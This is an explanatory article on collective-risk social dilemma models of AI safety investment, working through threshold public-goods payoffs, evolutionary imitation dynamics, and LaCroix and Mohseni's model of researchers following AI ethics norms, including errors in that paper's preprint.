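# Collective-risk social dilemma models of catastrophic AI development

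## The collective-risk game and its use for AI

A collective-risk social dilemma is a game in which a group avoids a probable shared loss only if enough of its members give up some of their own resources. The game came out of research on climate change. Since about 2020, a few researchers have applied it or similar models to the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

Suppose six companies are developing advanced AI. Each has 100 million dollars and can spend 10 million of it on safety work, such as testing its systems for dangerous behaviour. If at least three pay, there is no accident. If fewer pay, there is a 50% chance of an accident that costs every company 80% of its starting money, whether or not it paid. All six decide at the same time, and none can hold the others to a promise. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and they leave out much of the harm a real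 catastrophe would cause.

### The rules

Each company's starting wealth is its endowment, $b$. The cost, $c$, is the fraction of the endowment that a contributor pays, here 0.1, so each contributor pays $cb$, or 10 million. The group size, $N$, is six. The required number, $n^*$, is the smallest number of contributors that averts the loss, here three. Some authors state this threshold as a fraction of the group, $p^*$, and round $p^*N$ up to a whole number. The perceived risk, $r$, is the believed probability of the loss if too few companies contribute, here 0.5. The magnitude, $m$, is the believed fraction of the endowment that would then be lost, here 0.8. Paying is called contributing or cooperating, and keeping the money is called defecting.

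This notation follows *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021). A defector ends with $b$ if the group reaches $n^*$ and expects $b(1 - rm)$ if it does not. A contributor gets $cb$ less in either case. Because $r$ and $m$ enter only as a product, a 50% chance of losing 80% counts the same as an 80% chance of losing 50%. This simplifies the mathematics, but people who fear ruin more than a smaller, likelier loss with the same expected value would not treat the two risks as equal.

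For any one company, everything then depends on how many of the other five pay (expected payoffs in millions of dollars):

| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 90 | 60 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 90 | 100 |

The six companies together expect 360 million if nobody pays and keep 570 million if exactly three pay. But each company would prefer to be one of the three that don't pay.

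### Linear and threshold public goods

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples, and ask whether AI safety is one too. They worry about free riding, because a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures while everyone benefits, so markets may supply too little safety. In the collective-risk game, the public good is the absence of the disaster.

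How strong the temptation to free-ride is depends on how contributions add up. In a linear public good, every contribution adds the same amount. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, describe the standard version: contributors pay into a pot, the pot grows by a factor $F$, and all $N$ members share it equally whether they paid or not. When $F$ lies between 1 and $N$, each contribution makes the group richer and the giver poorer. Take two companies with 100 million each, a contribution of 10 million and $F = 1.6$. Every 10 million paid in becomes 16 million, of which each company receives 8. (Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.)

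| | B contributes | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 106, 106 | 98, 108 |
| **A defects** | 108, 98 | 100, 100 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each actor is 2 million better off defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end with 100 million instead of the 106 million they could have had by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice.

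In the threshold-good version, the same two companies face the disaster described above, with the same cost and the same expected loss of 40 million each, and both must contribute to avert it.

| | B contributes | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 90, 90 | 50, 60 |
| **A defects** | 60, 50 | 60, 60 |

Here A does best by matching B. The game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. It has two Nash equilibria, one in which both companies contribute and one in which both defect. Both companies end up with more in the first, but a company that contributes alone ends up with 50, the worst result in the table.

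The distinction matters in arguments about AI policy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and rejects the view that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across the board) is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best move. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) summarises the case made by other writers that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. If they are right, convincing each side that the other will hold back could be enough to stop the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would still gain by racing, so somebody would have to change the payoffs.

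The six-company game fits neither of these exactly and is closer to "three in a boat, two must row", a case that Pacheco and colleagues borrow from earlier work. In that case, you can rest if two others are already rowing, but you should row if only one is. Everyone defecting is a Nash equilibrium, since a lone contributor would fall from 60 to 50. Every arrangement in which exactly three companies contribute is also an equilibrium, because a contributor who dropped out would fall from 90 to 60 and a fourth contributor would spend 10 million for no gain. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so the game has 21 equilibria (leaving aside those in which companies choose at random), none of which has all six contributing.

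If the expected loss instead fell linearly, with each of the six contributions removing one sixth of every company's expected loss of 40 million, no company would contribute. A contribution would save the group 40 million, but it would cost the giver 10 million and save that company only about 6.7 million. The threshold concentrates all the benefit on the third contribution, so the company that makes it spends 10 million to save itself 40 million. The first two contributions achieve nothing without a third, and a fourth adds nothing. Real safety work probably falls between these extremes, and the sharp step is an assumption of the model.

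This also affects whether the game counts as a social dilemma. LaCroix and Mohseni define a social dilemma as a game in which each individual earns more by defecting, but everyone is worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma fits this definition, but the six-company game does not quite fit, because contributing is the better choice in the middle row of its payoff table. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) uses a looser test that suits threshold games better. Players must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when they cooperate alone, and either greed or fear must give them a reason to defect. The six-company game has both. Greed appears in the bottom row, where a defector keeps 100 instead of 90, and fear appears in the top row, where a contributor pays and still faces the disaster. Players do better when all cooperate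 than when all defect if $rm$ exceeds $c$, and here $rm$ is 0.4 and $c$ is 0.1.

### Imitation in place of calculation

Nash equilibria show where a group could settle, but there are 21 of them, and the definition gives no way to tell which one to expect. The concept also assumes that players know the payoffs and correctly guess what the others will do. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study how traits spread, assumes less. Its players look at how others are doing and tend to copy whoever seems more successful, rather than calculate what to do.

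In outline, the models start with a population of $Z$ players, some of whom contribute while the rest defect. Chance sorts them into groups of $N$, the groups play, and the modeller works out the average payoff of each strategy. Then one player at random compares itself with another and copies the other's strategy with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\pi_{\text{other}} - \pi_{\text{own}})}}$$

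where the two $\pi$ terms are the average payoffs of the strategies and $\lambda$ sets how strongly payoffs steer imitation. With equal payoffs the chance is one half. With $\lambda = 5$ and an endowment of 1, the values in LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, a player copies a strategy that earns 0.1 more with probability 62%, and one that earns 0.1 less with probability 38%. So mistakes are common, and players also switch at random now and then. The population never comes to rest, and modellers therefore report its stationary distribution, the long-run proportion of time it spends in each state.

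For very large populations the randomness averages out, and a single equation, the replicator equation, gives the rate at which the contributors' share $x$ changes:

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(f_C - f_D)$$

Here $f_C$ and $f_D$ are the average payoffs of contributors and defectors. Contributing spreads when contributors earn more on average than defectors and declines when they earn less.

Contributors can earn more than defectors on average, even though in any one group a defector finishes ahead of a contributor by exactly $cb$. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, infer from this gap that rational players in a one-shot game would defect. This does not follow, because a company deciding whether to supply the third contribution gets 90 if it contributes and 60 if it doesn't, and the 100 that some other company will get doesn't affect that choice. Contributing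 can spread by imitation for the same reason. A contributor's group always includes at least one contributor, itself, so contributors are in successful groups somewhat more often than defectors are. If the disaster is bad enough relative to the cost of contributing, that advantage outweighs the cost. Santos and Pacheco also find that risk can sustain a stable mixture of contributors and defectors, provided that enough players contribute to begin with.

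Such results depend on which strategies the players can use. Deng and Chu (2011), in *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, found that the stability of giving the threshold amount was fragile in their threshold game, and that players who gave nothing could invade. A more basic limit is that imitation requires survivors to imitate, and it describes a series of recoverable failures more naturally than a single final failure.

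### From climate change to AI

Manfred Milinski and colleagues named the game in 2008, in a paper on "simulated dangerous climate change". They had people play it over several rounds, trying to prevent a loss rather than build up a gain as in the usual public-goods experiment. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) summarizes the experimental record as showing that human groups reach the target mostly when the risk is high.

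Theorists took up the game almost immediately. Jing Wang and colleagues published an evolutionary analysis of threshold games with collective risk in 2009. Santos and Pacheco simplified the game to one round and a yes-or-no choice, with players losing everything they have left if disaster strikes. LaCroix and Mohseni later added $m$ to allow for partial losses. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, restored the multiple rounds to see whether players would contribute early, contribute a steady share, or wait and make up what was missing. The main theory was in place by the time Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014) wrote about climate governance and its many failed summits. Work on the game continues. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026), for instance, some players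 pay to learn how high the risk is before they decide.

Two quite different works brought these ideas to AI around 2020. LaCroix and Mohseni used the threshold game to study adherence to norms. They noted that researchers had applied the same framework to climate change, nuclear proliferation and conflicts over water, but that it had "yet to be applied" to cooperation on AI safety and ethics. In their model, a contributor is an AI researcher who follows a proposed ethical guideline, a group is something like a laboratory or a university department, and the loss is whatever bad consequence people expect if too few comply. The six-company example above goes a step beyond their model by replacing the failure of a guideline with a catastrophe.

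*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019, revised January 2020) presents a race model in which developers compete for a prize and can move faster by skipping safety precautions, at the risk of a disaster. In the main model, the disaster strikes only the developer who took the risk. A variant in the supplement has a shared disaster, but it sets no number of safe developers required to avert the disaster for everybody. The paper is linked to the climate literature through its co-author Francisco Santos, of Santos and Pacheco.

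Research on AI and collective action was a small field, and the threshold game is a small part of it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) counted "only a few formal modelling studies" of AI races and cited four. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), de Neufville summarised a review he had written with Seth Baum and called the wider literature on AI and collective action "still young". More models of a shared AI disaster have appeared since, but recent ones tend to follow earlier models of AI races. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the danger to all firms grows as the most advanced AI pulls ahead of a safety threshold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a scenario in which three companies face a common hazard.

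In other studies that combine the game with AI, AI takes part in the game rather than being the source of the danger. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* has language models play it, while *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) studies AI persuasion of human players, who face an 80% chance of disaster if they miss their target. These experiments are relevant to how machines and people cooperate, but they provide little evidence about whether AI companies will pay for safety.

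## When one more contributor changes the outcome

In the six-company example, a company gains from contributing only if exactly two of the other five contribute. Usually it doesn't know how many will, so it has to estimate how likely its own contribution is to change the outcome.

### The condition for contributing to pay

Suppose that a share $x$ of a large population contributes and that chance sorts the players into groups of $N$. Pick any player. Each of the $N-1$ others in its group contributes with probability $x$, which leaves three cases:

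- At most $n^*-2$ of the others contribute. The group falls short whatever the player does, so contributing just costs it $cb$.
- Exactly $n^*-1$ of the others contribute. The player's contribution averts the loss, which saves it $rmb$ on average and costs it $cb$.
- At least $n^*$ of the others contribute. The group succeeds either way, and contributing again just costs $cb$.

The player pays the cost in every case but gets the saving only in the middle one. Averaging over the cases gives the advantage of contributing over defecting:

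$$f_C - f_D = b\left[\,rm\binom{N-1}{n^*-1}x^{\,n^*-1}(1-x)^{N-n^*} - c\,\right]$$

So contributing pays when

$$rm\binom{N-1}{n^*-1}x^{\,n^*-1}(1-x)^{N-n^*} > c$$

Everything after $rm$ on the left is the decisive probability, the chance that exactly $n^*-1$ of the others contribute. The term $x^{n^*-1}$ is the chance that a particular set of $n^*-1$ players all contribute, $(1-x)^{N-n^*}$ is the chance that the rest all defect, and the binomial coefficient is the number of such sets. Multiplying by $rm$ gives the expected saving as a fraction of the endowment, and $c$ is the fraction a contributor gives up.

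The decisive probability is low both when almost nobody contributes and when almost everybody does, unless the threshold is a single contributor or the whole group. It peaks at $x = (n^*-1)/(N-1)$, where the average number of contributors among the other players is $n^*-1$.

Several papers contributed to this result, including the 2009 analysis by Jing Wang and colleagues. Pacheco and colleagues supplied the method for threshold games. They draw the groups at random, average the payoffs, and find the shares at which the two strategies earn the same. Santos and Pacheco give the formula with $m = 1$ and express their results in terms of the ratio of cost to risk, $c/r$. With partial losses the ratio becomes $c/rm$. If the cost and the expected loss both double, the shares at which contributing starts and stops earning more than not contributing do not change.

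### A worked example

Take $N = 6$, $n^* = 3$ and $c = 0.1$, the values in Santos and Pacheco's main illustration, and let $rm = 0.5$. In terms of the six companies, each still starts with 100 million dollars, and the chance of an accident is still 50%, but an accident now wipes out the whole endowment. The condition becomes

$$0.5 \times 10x^2(1-x)^3 > 0.1$$

so the decisive probability, $10x^2(1-x)^3$, has to exceed 0.2. It peaks at $x = 0.4$ with a value of 0.346, which leaves some room. Solving for equality gives two shares, about 0.196 and 0.631.

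| Share who contribute | Decisive probability | Average gain from contributing (millions) | Chance that a random group succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.073 | −6.4 | 2% |
| 19.6% | 0.200 | 0 | 9% |
| 30% | 0.309 | +5.4 | 26% |
| 40% | 0.346 | +7.3 | 46% |
| 50% | 0.313 | +5.6 | 66% |
| 63.1% | 0.200 | 0 | 86% |
| 80% | 0.051 | −7.4 | 98% |

The lower of the two shares, 19.6%, is the tipping share. If fewer players contribute, contributors earn less than defectors, players copy the defectors, and contributing dies out. Just above it, nine groups in ten still fail, but a contribution rescues a group often enough that contributors earn more than defectors, so contributing spreads until the share reaches 63.1%. Beyond that, too many contributions go to groups that would have succeeded without them, and the share falls back. The population therefore settles into a stable mixture of contributors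 and defectors.

Players average about 86.7 million in this mixture, compared with 50 million under universal defection, but about 14% of groups still fail because they happen to have fewer than three contributors. The average payoff would be highest, at about 91.2 million, if 83% of the population contributed, and only about 1% of groups would then fail. But each contributor would gain by defecting, so imitation would bring the share of contributors back down.

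The same numbers apply to a single group of six if $x$ is a company's belief about how likely each rival is to contribute, rather than a share of a population. A company should keep its money if it gives each rival an independent 10% chance of contributing, but should contribute if it puts that chance at 40%. At 80% it should keep its money again, because the others will probably manage without it. Its beliefs about its rivals can thus matter as much as its beliefs about the danger. If all six contribute with probability 0.196, or all with probability 0.631, no company can do better by changing its own behaviour, so both are Nash equilibria in which companies choose at random.

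The tipping share depends heavily on how the model calculates the disaster's loss. Santos and Pacheco describe the disaster as taking whatever players have left, but in their formula contributors lose the full $cb$ on top of the loss, so a contributor in a ruined group would end up in debt. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* instead applies the loss only to what remains after contributing. A player in a failed group then loses less by contributing, because the disaster might have taken part of that money anyway. With the example's other values unchanged, this rule lowers the tipping share by about a third, from about 20% to about 13%, while the stable mixture barely moves, from 63.1% to 63.7%.

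### When defection always wins, and when it doesn't

If $rm$ times the peak of the decisive probability doesn't exceed $c$, defectors earn more at every share of contributors, and contributing dies out from any starting point. In the example, where the peak is 0.346, this happens whenever $rm$ is below about 0.29.

In many of these cases, the players would still do better if they all contributed. Suppose $rm$ is 0.25. Each company keeps 75 million on average if all defect and 90 million if all contribute. But even at the most favourable share of contributors, contributing costs a company 10 million and saves it only about 8.6 million on average. A company that knew its contribution was decisive would still contribute, since it would save 25 million, but the chance of being decisive is too small. The population therefore behaves as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma.

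Raising the shared risk makes the rare decisive contribution more valuable. Once $rm$ passes 0.29, contributing has a higher payoff than defecting over a range of contributor shares, and the population has two stable states, universal defection and a mixture with many contributors. The main problem is then coordination, because players who start above the tipping share will reach the better state without any change to the payoffs. If a temporary subsidy for safety work carried the population past the tipping share, contributing would keep spreading after the subsidy ended, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma pattern the subsidy would raise contributions only while it lasted. Some free riding remains even in the better state, because it is a mixture.

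If success requires every member of the group to contribute, so that $n^* = N$, the probability of being decisive is $x^{N-1}$. This rises to 1 at $x = 1$, where every player is certain to be decisive. Universal contribution is then stable whenever $rm$ exceeds $c$, because nobody can free-ride without triggering the danger. The tipping share is $(c/rm)^{1/(N-1)}$. For two companies with $c = 0.1$ and $rm = 0.4$, it is 0.25, so a company should contribute if it thinks the other has more than a 25% chance of doing so, as in the stag hunt table in the previous section. For six companies with the same $c$ and $rm = 0.5$, it is about 72%, so each company needs far more confidence that the others will contribute.

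Universal contribution can also be stable with a lower threshold if contributions beyond it do some good. In Pacheco and colleagues' stag hunt, a group below the threshold gets nothing, but above it each further contribution adds to a shared benefit. They prove that when a contributor's own share of that addition exceeds the cost of contributing, the stable mixture disappears and only the tipping share remains. A population that starts above that share moves to everyone contributing, and one that starts below it moves to nobody contributing. So the stable mixture in the collective-risk game depends on assuming that safety work beyond the required amount is worthless, or at least worth less to the company doing it than it costs.

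The reasoning changes only slightly when the risk curve is gradual. The average reduction in a player's expected loss must then exceed the cost of contributing, whether that reduction comes in one step or several. *The Increased Risk of Joint Venture Promotes Social Cooperation* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2013) considers joint ventures of roughly this sort, in which groups with few cooperators can succeed but probably won't. A conference paper by Wang, Zhu and colleagues on a threshold game with risk reports four patterns as the game's parameters change, including one in which cooperation always wins.

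That last pattern cannot arise in a large population under the formula above if $n^*$ is at least 2 and contributing has a positive cost. When nobody contributes, one contributor alone cannot change the outcome, so universal defection is stable however severe the disaster. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) studies a richer model in which risk and cost respond to the level of cooperation. Stable cooperation can then survive at low risk and minimal cost, but universal defection, with risk and cost at their maximum, always remains attainable.

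### Crossing the tipping share

Some players who contribute no matter what can help a population get past the barrier. Dong, Guo and colleagues find that in N-person stag hunts, a minority of these committed cooperators makes coordination easier but lowers the equilibrium level of cooperation. The worked example suggests why, assuming the other players respond only to which choice has the higher payoff. If 10% of the population always contributes, the tipping point is still 19.6% of the whole population and the stable mixture is still 63.1%. Only about 11% of the remaining players then have to contribute for contributing to spread, but only 59% of them contribute in the stable mixture, because the committed players already supply part of that 63.1%. If a fifth of the population were committed, it would start above the tipping point.

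A run of chance switches to contributing can also carry a population past the tipping share. The replicator equation has no randomness, so once the share of contributors is below that level, it can only fall. But in Santos and Pacheco's noisy simulations of 50 players, a high-risk population spends most of its time with contributors in the majority, wherever it starts. The push towards defection is weak. With the worked example's payoffs, five contributors among 50 players and $\lambda = 5$, imitation is only about 1.5 times as likely to remove a contributor as to add one. With so few contributors, random switches mostly turn defectors into contributors, because there are more defectors.

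When the population is no larger than the group, however, Pacheco and colleagues show that contributors are always at a disadvantage, with or without a threshold. Everyone shares the same success or failure, so contributors can't earn more by ending up in better groups, and they always earn less than defectors by the amount they contribute. This complicates applying the model to AI, where the few leading companies may all belong to one group. A company whose contribution was preventing the disaster would keep contributing if it worked out the consequences of its own choice, but would defect if it copied whoever did best in the group. For a handful of developers, then, it matters a great deal which of these ways of deciding is closer to what they actually do.

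### More than one round

So far every player has decided once, without seeing what the others do, but real groups can usually watch one another and adjust. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) takes up the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that two parties who don't trust each other with one large payment may manage a series of small ones, because each can test the other's good faith by risking only a small payment.

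The simplest model has two players, who must together raise an amount equal to one player's endowment, so a fair share is half of what each player has. If they miss the target, both lose everything they have left with probability $r$. In a single round, fair sharing can be an equilibrium only if $r$ exceeds one half, since otherwise a player would rather keep the whole endowment and risk losing it. Even then, a player's fair share is wasted if the other player gives nothing. If no players give everything, fair sharing spreads only if more than $(1-r)/r$ of the population already does it, which is 25% when $r = 0.8$.

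A second round allows a more careful strategy, which is to pay nothing at first and then pay the fair share if the other player has already paid. Such a conditional cooperator never wastes a payment on a defector. It also makes paying early more attractive, because an early contribution can now prompt the other player to pay the missing half. One player still has to pay first, because if both wait, neither pays and they miss the target. When Hilbe and colleagues started the model from thousands of random populations, more of the populations learned to reach the target with two rounds than with one.

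The benefit of the extra round depends on the risk. At low risk, nobody contributes in either version. The gain is largest at intermediate risk, where players who contribute early make up the majority and benefit from the conditional cooperators around them. At high risk, players tend to hold back until the second round, and when failure means certain ruin, late contributions are twice as common as early ones. In larger simulations, additional rounds also partly offset the difficulty bigger groups have coordinating, but some groups still miss the target even with 12 rounds and near-certain ruin.

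*Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions* (2023) also finds that conditional cooperators, who respond to what others do, help contributions get started, but in this model the effect is strongest when risk is low.

The tendency to delay is stronger still in the ten-round game of Abou Chakra and Traulsen, which follows the design of Milinski's experiment. Six players have 20 units each, can pay up to 2 units per round, and need 60 units between them. When the risk is high, players who contribute steadily lose out to players who pay nothing for five rounds and then the maximum in each of the last five. If the pool is still empty after five rounds, the group can reach 60 only if all six pay the maximum in every remaining round. Each player is then certain to be decisive if the others pay, just as in the one-round game with $n^* =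 N$. Waiting therefore removes the chance to free-ride, but it also means that any shortfall makes the group miss the target. When Abou Chakra and Traulsen let early payments earn enough interest, most contributions moved to the first half of the game, although cooperation became less stable.

*Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018) models a game in which the loss can strike in every round, in the first round, in the last round, or in one round at random, and each contribution lowers the risk from then on. Waiting worked well only if players knew when the danger would come and could still remove it in time. When losses could recur or come without warning, contributing early was more successful, whether or not some players were richer than others. An AI accident probably wouldn't come on an announced date, so the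 versions with unpredictable losses seem closer to that case than the game with a fixed deadline.

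## LaCroix and Mohseni's model of AI agreements

By 2019, governments, companies and other organisations had published at least 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, most of them since 2016. No law obliges AI researchers to follow these principles, and LaCroix and Mohseni built their model to find out when researchers might follow them anyway. They cite evidence that such codes do little in practice, including a 2018 study in which Andrew McNamara and colleagues found almost no effect on the behaviour of technology professionals. Some critics propose better principles, or appeals to researchers' character instead of to rules. LaCroix and Mohseni object that this only adds more advice that nobody has to take. They set aside the content of the advice and examine whether a researcher benefits from following it, given what everyone else is doing.

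### Researchers, laboratories and norms

The model has 100 players, who represent the world's AI researchers. They play in groups of equal size, which represent laboratories, university departments and other units that can share a norm. LaCroix and Mohseni vary the group size from 1 to 20. Each player either follows a proposed norm (contributes) or ignores it (defects). The payoffs are those set out in the first section. The cost of following a norm might be extra work on precautions or lost income, for instance from turning down a contract to build autonomous weapons.

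LaCroix and Mohseni assume that anyone who agrees to follow the norm does so. They addressed empty promises separately, in a 2021 conference poster on "cheap-talk declarations" listed in LaCroix's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026).

The groups in the model do not persist, unlike real laboratories, which keep many of their members from year to year, so that a norm established there can last. Payoffs in the model are averages over all the ways of dividing the population at random. Players never learn how their own group did, and compare only the average payoffs of contributors and defectors across the whole population.

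The model also confines losses to the group that failed. That makes sense for a laboratory that ignores a guideline and suffers a scandal, but an AI catastrophe would also hit laboratories that had followed every norm. Applying the model to catastrophe would require treating all the relevant developers as a single group, and as the previous section explained, imitation within a single group always works against contributors.

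### One step of the process

At each step, the model randomly selects two players, one who may change behaviour and one who serves as a role model. If they behave differently, the first copies the second with the probability given by the imitation formula from the first section, known as the Fermi function.

In the worked example from the previous section, with groups of six, three contributors needed, $c = 0.1$ and $rm = 0.5$, if 30 of the 100 players contribute, they earn an average of about 0.054 of the endowment more than defectors. The chance of picking a defector and then a contributor as the role model is $70/100 \times 30/99$, or about 21%, and the defector then copies the contributor with probability 57%. The opposite order is equally likely, but the contributor then copies the defector with probability only 43%, so contributing spreads, though slowly and with many reversals.

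At each step, a player switches strategy at random instead of imitating another player with probability $\mu = 0.10$, the random-switching rate. LaCroix and Mohseni interpret this as experimentation, error or noise.

Let $k$ be the current number of contributors and $Z$ the population size. The probability that $k$ rises by one in a single step is

$$T^{+}(k) = (1-\mu)\,\frac{k}{Z}\,\frac{Z-k}{Z-1}\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(f_C-f_D)}} + \frac{\mu}{2}$$

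The probability that it falls by one, $T^{-}(k)$, is the same except that the exponent has a plus sign. (The preprint prints these signs the wrong way round, as explained below.)

The difference $T^{+}(k) - T^{-}(k)$ is the gradient of selection. It is positive where contributors earn more than defectors, so contributing tends to spread, and negative where they earn less. Where it crosses zero, the population has either a tipping point or a stable mix of contributors and defectors.

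The gradient shows which way the population tends to move, but not how much of its time it spends in each place. For that, LaCroix and Mohseni compute the stationary distribution. The number of contributors changes by at most one per step, so over the long run it must go from $k$ to $k+1$ as often as it comes back. If $\sigma_k$ is the proportion of time with $k$ contributors, then

$$\sigma_k\,T^{+}(k) = \sigma_{k+1}\,T^{-}(k+1)$$

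Applying this to each pair of neighbouring states gives the whole distribution. The distribution doesn't depend on where the population started, because random switching lets it reach any state from any other.

### Four long-run outcomes

LaCroix and Mohseni sort their results into four outcomes:

| Stable states | Where the population spends most of its time |
|---|---|
| Universal defection only | Near universal defection |
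| Universal defection and a mixture | Near universal defection |
| Universal defection and a mixture | Near the mixture |
| Universal cooperation only | Near universal cooperation |

LaCroix and Mohseni count the last two rows as successes. The middle two rows have the same stable states and can have the same tipping share. They differ in how often chance carries the population over the tipping share in each direction, so a policy that makes a good outcome stable may still leave the population in the bad one nearly all the time.

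Universal cooperation is rare. When contributing has a positive cost, universal cooperation can be the sole stable state only in groups of one, where each researcher's own contribution is enough to avert the loss. In larger groups, either the first contributor achieves nothing, or the last one is unnecessary, or both.

The list does not separately cover the case where a single contributor is enough to protect a group of two or more. Universal defection is then unstable, because a lone contributor averts its own loss, and the population can settle only into a mixture of contributors and defectors. This happens in groups of two when half must contribute, a combination that LaCroix and Mohseni simulate. With $c = 0.1$ and $rm = 0.5$, the mixture has 80% contributors. They mention such games, which they call anti-coordination games, but their summary describes universal defection as stable whenever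 a mixture is stable.

### Checking the formulas

The appendix to the preprint contains several formulas that contradict the rest of the paper. For the average payoff of contributors, it gives

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N} \frac{n}{N}\binom{N}{n}x^{n}(1-x)^{N-n}\,\pi_C(n)$$

where $n$ is the number of contributors in a group and $\pi_C(n)$ is what each of them gets. The weights in an average should add up to 1, but these add up to $x$, the share of contributors. The sum is therefore the contributors' payoff spread over the whole population, and it has to be divided by $x$ to give the payoff per contributor. The matching sum for defectors has to be divided by $1-x$. After both divisions, the difference between the averages is exactly the formula in the previous section.

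Without the divisions, the defectors' sum would be close to zero when nearly everyone contributes, because there are so few defectors. Contributing would then appear better than defecting even if there were no danger, so universal defection could never be the only stable state. But LaCroix and Mohseni report that it can be, and show an example, so their simulations can't have used the sums as printed.

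The sign error is in the probabilities of gaining and losing a contributor. As printed, the population becomes less likely to gain a contributor as contributors earn more, which contradicts a lemma in the same appendix. The imitation formula in the main text and the appendix's formula for the gradient of selection both have the right sign.

Two smaller errors look like typos. The appendix's payoff formula omits a "1 −" that appears in the main text, and without it a failed group would get nothing, however small the risk. The formula for the stationary distribution omits the state with no contributors, where a population of defectors would spend much of its time.

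All of these are faults in the preprint, and they don't show that the results are wrong. The philosophy journal *Synthese* published the final version in 2022.

### How much depends on the noise

LaCroix and Mohseni describe their results as robust for any positive, finite $\lambda$ and any $\mu$ between 0 and 1. This is right for the direction of imitation, because changing $\lambda$ makes players more or less sensitive to a difference in payoffs but cannot change which strategy has the higher payoff. This reasoning does not extend to the time the population spends in each state, which is the only difference between the two middle outcomes in the table.

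In the worked example with $\lambda = 5$, $\mu = 0.10$ and 100 players, the population spends nearly all its time above the tipping share, mostly with around 60% contributing. If players switched at random only once in 100,000 steps, the same population would spend most of its time with no contributors at all. Chance would eventually eliminate the last contributor, and only a random switch could produce a new one. Whether the example counts as a success or a failure therefore depends on how often players switch at random, even when the payoffs and the tipping share stay the same.

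As the strength of imitation, $\lambda$, approaches zero, copying becomes a coin toss, and the population spends about as much time with contributors in the majority as in the minority, even in a game where defecting always yields a higher payoff. Larger populations are less likely to cross a tipping share by luck, because chance averages out.

The printed formula for random switching adds $\mu/2$, or 5 percentage points, to both the chance of gaining a contributor and the chance of losing one, however many there are. Read literally, it would allow a population in which all 100 players contribute to gain a 101st contributor. More commonly, a randomly chosen player picks one of the two behaviours at random. Under that rule, a population with only 10 contributors in the worked example would gain contributors on average, even though they earn less than defectors. Imitation would remove about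 0.013 contributors per step, but random switching would add 0.04.

With $\mu = 0.10$, some of the cooperation in a simulation may come from noise rather than from any advantage of cooperating. It is an empirical question whether one decision in ten is a reasonable noise rate for researchers choosing whether to follow a norm. The answer affects predictions about whether cooperation will prevail, but not the conclusions about which changes make contributing more attractive.

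### What lowering the cost achieves

The clearest result is that players cooperate more when a norm costs less to follow. This can be seen without simulations, because the cost is subtracted from the advantage of contributing whatever the other players do. The size of the effect is less obvious. The table below ignores the noise and varies only the cost, keeping the groups of six, the threshold of three and the expected loss of 50%.

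| Cost, as a share of the endowment | Tipping share | Stable mixture | Groups that succeed in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 86% | over 99% |
| 5% | 12% | 74% | 95% |
| 10% | 20% | 63% | 86% |
| 15% | 29% | 52% | 69% |
| 18% | none | none | none |

With a lower cost of cooperating, fewer people have to contribute before cooperation begins to spread, and it settles at a higher level. Above a cost of about 17%, there is no stable mix of cooperators and defectors, and everyone always ends up defecting.

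LaCroix and Mohseni stress that even a low cost does not ensure success. At a cost of 1%, a population below the 5% tipping share still drifts towards universal defection, although the drift is weak enough for a little noise to overcome it. A low cost can also be too high relative to the loss it averts. If a norm costs 1% of the endowment and averts an expected loss of only 2%, defectors do better at every share of contributors in these groups, because a contribution is too rarely decisive.

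The model has no rewards for cooperating or penalties for defecting, but they are easy to add. Since imitation depends only on the difference between the two payoffs, fining every defector or paying every contributor 5% of the endowment has the same effect on behaviour as cutting the cost of contributing from 10% to 5%. LaCroix and Mohseni cite evidence that rewards work better than punishments in similar dilemmas, but their model would not produce this difference.

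### From the results to advice

LaCroix and Mohseni draw five morals for people who write AI guidelines. Their advice to keep costs low follows directly from the model, and their preference for small groups mostly does too. Their advice to judge the risks accurately relies on how perceived risk affects the payoffs. The other two morals, on voluntary participation and modest proposals, rest on arguments that the simulations don't test.

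LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that voluntary participation may help cooperation spread. If people inclined to follow a norm can choose to work together, their groups will succeed more often and set an example for others. This is plausible, but their model assigns people to groups at random instead of letting them choose.

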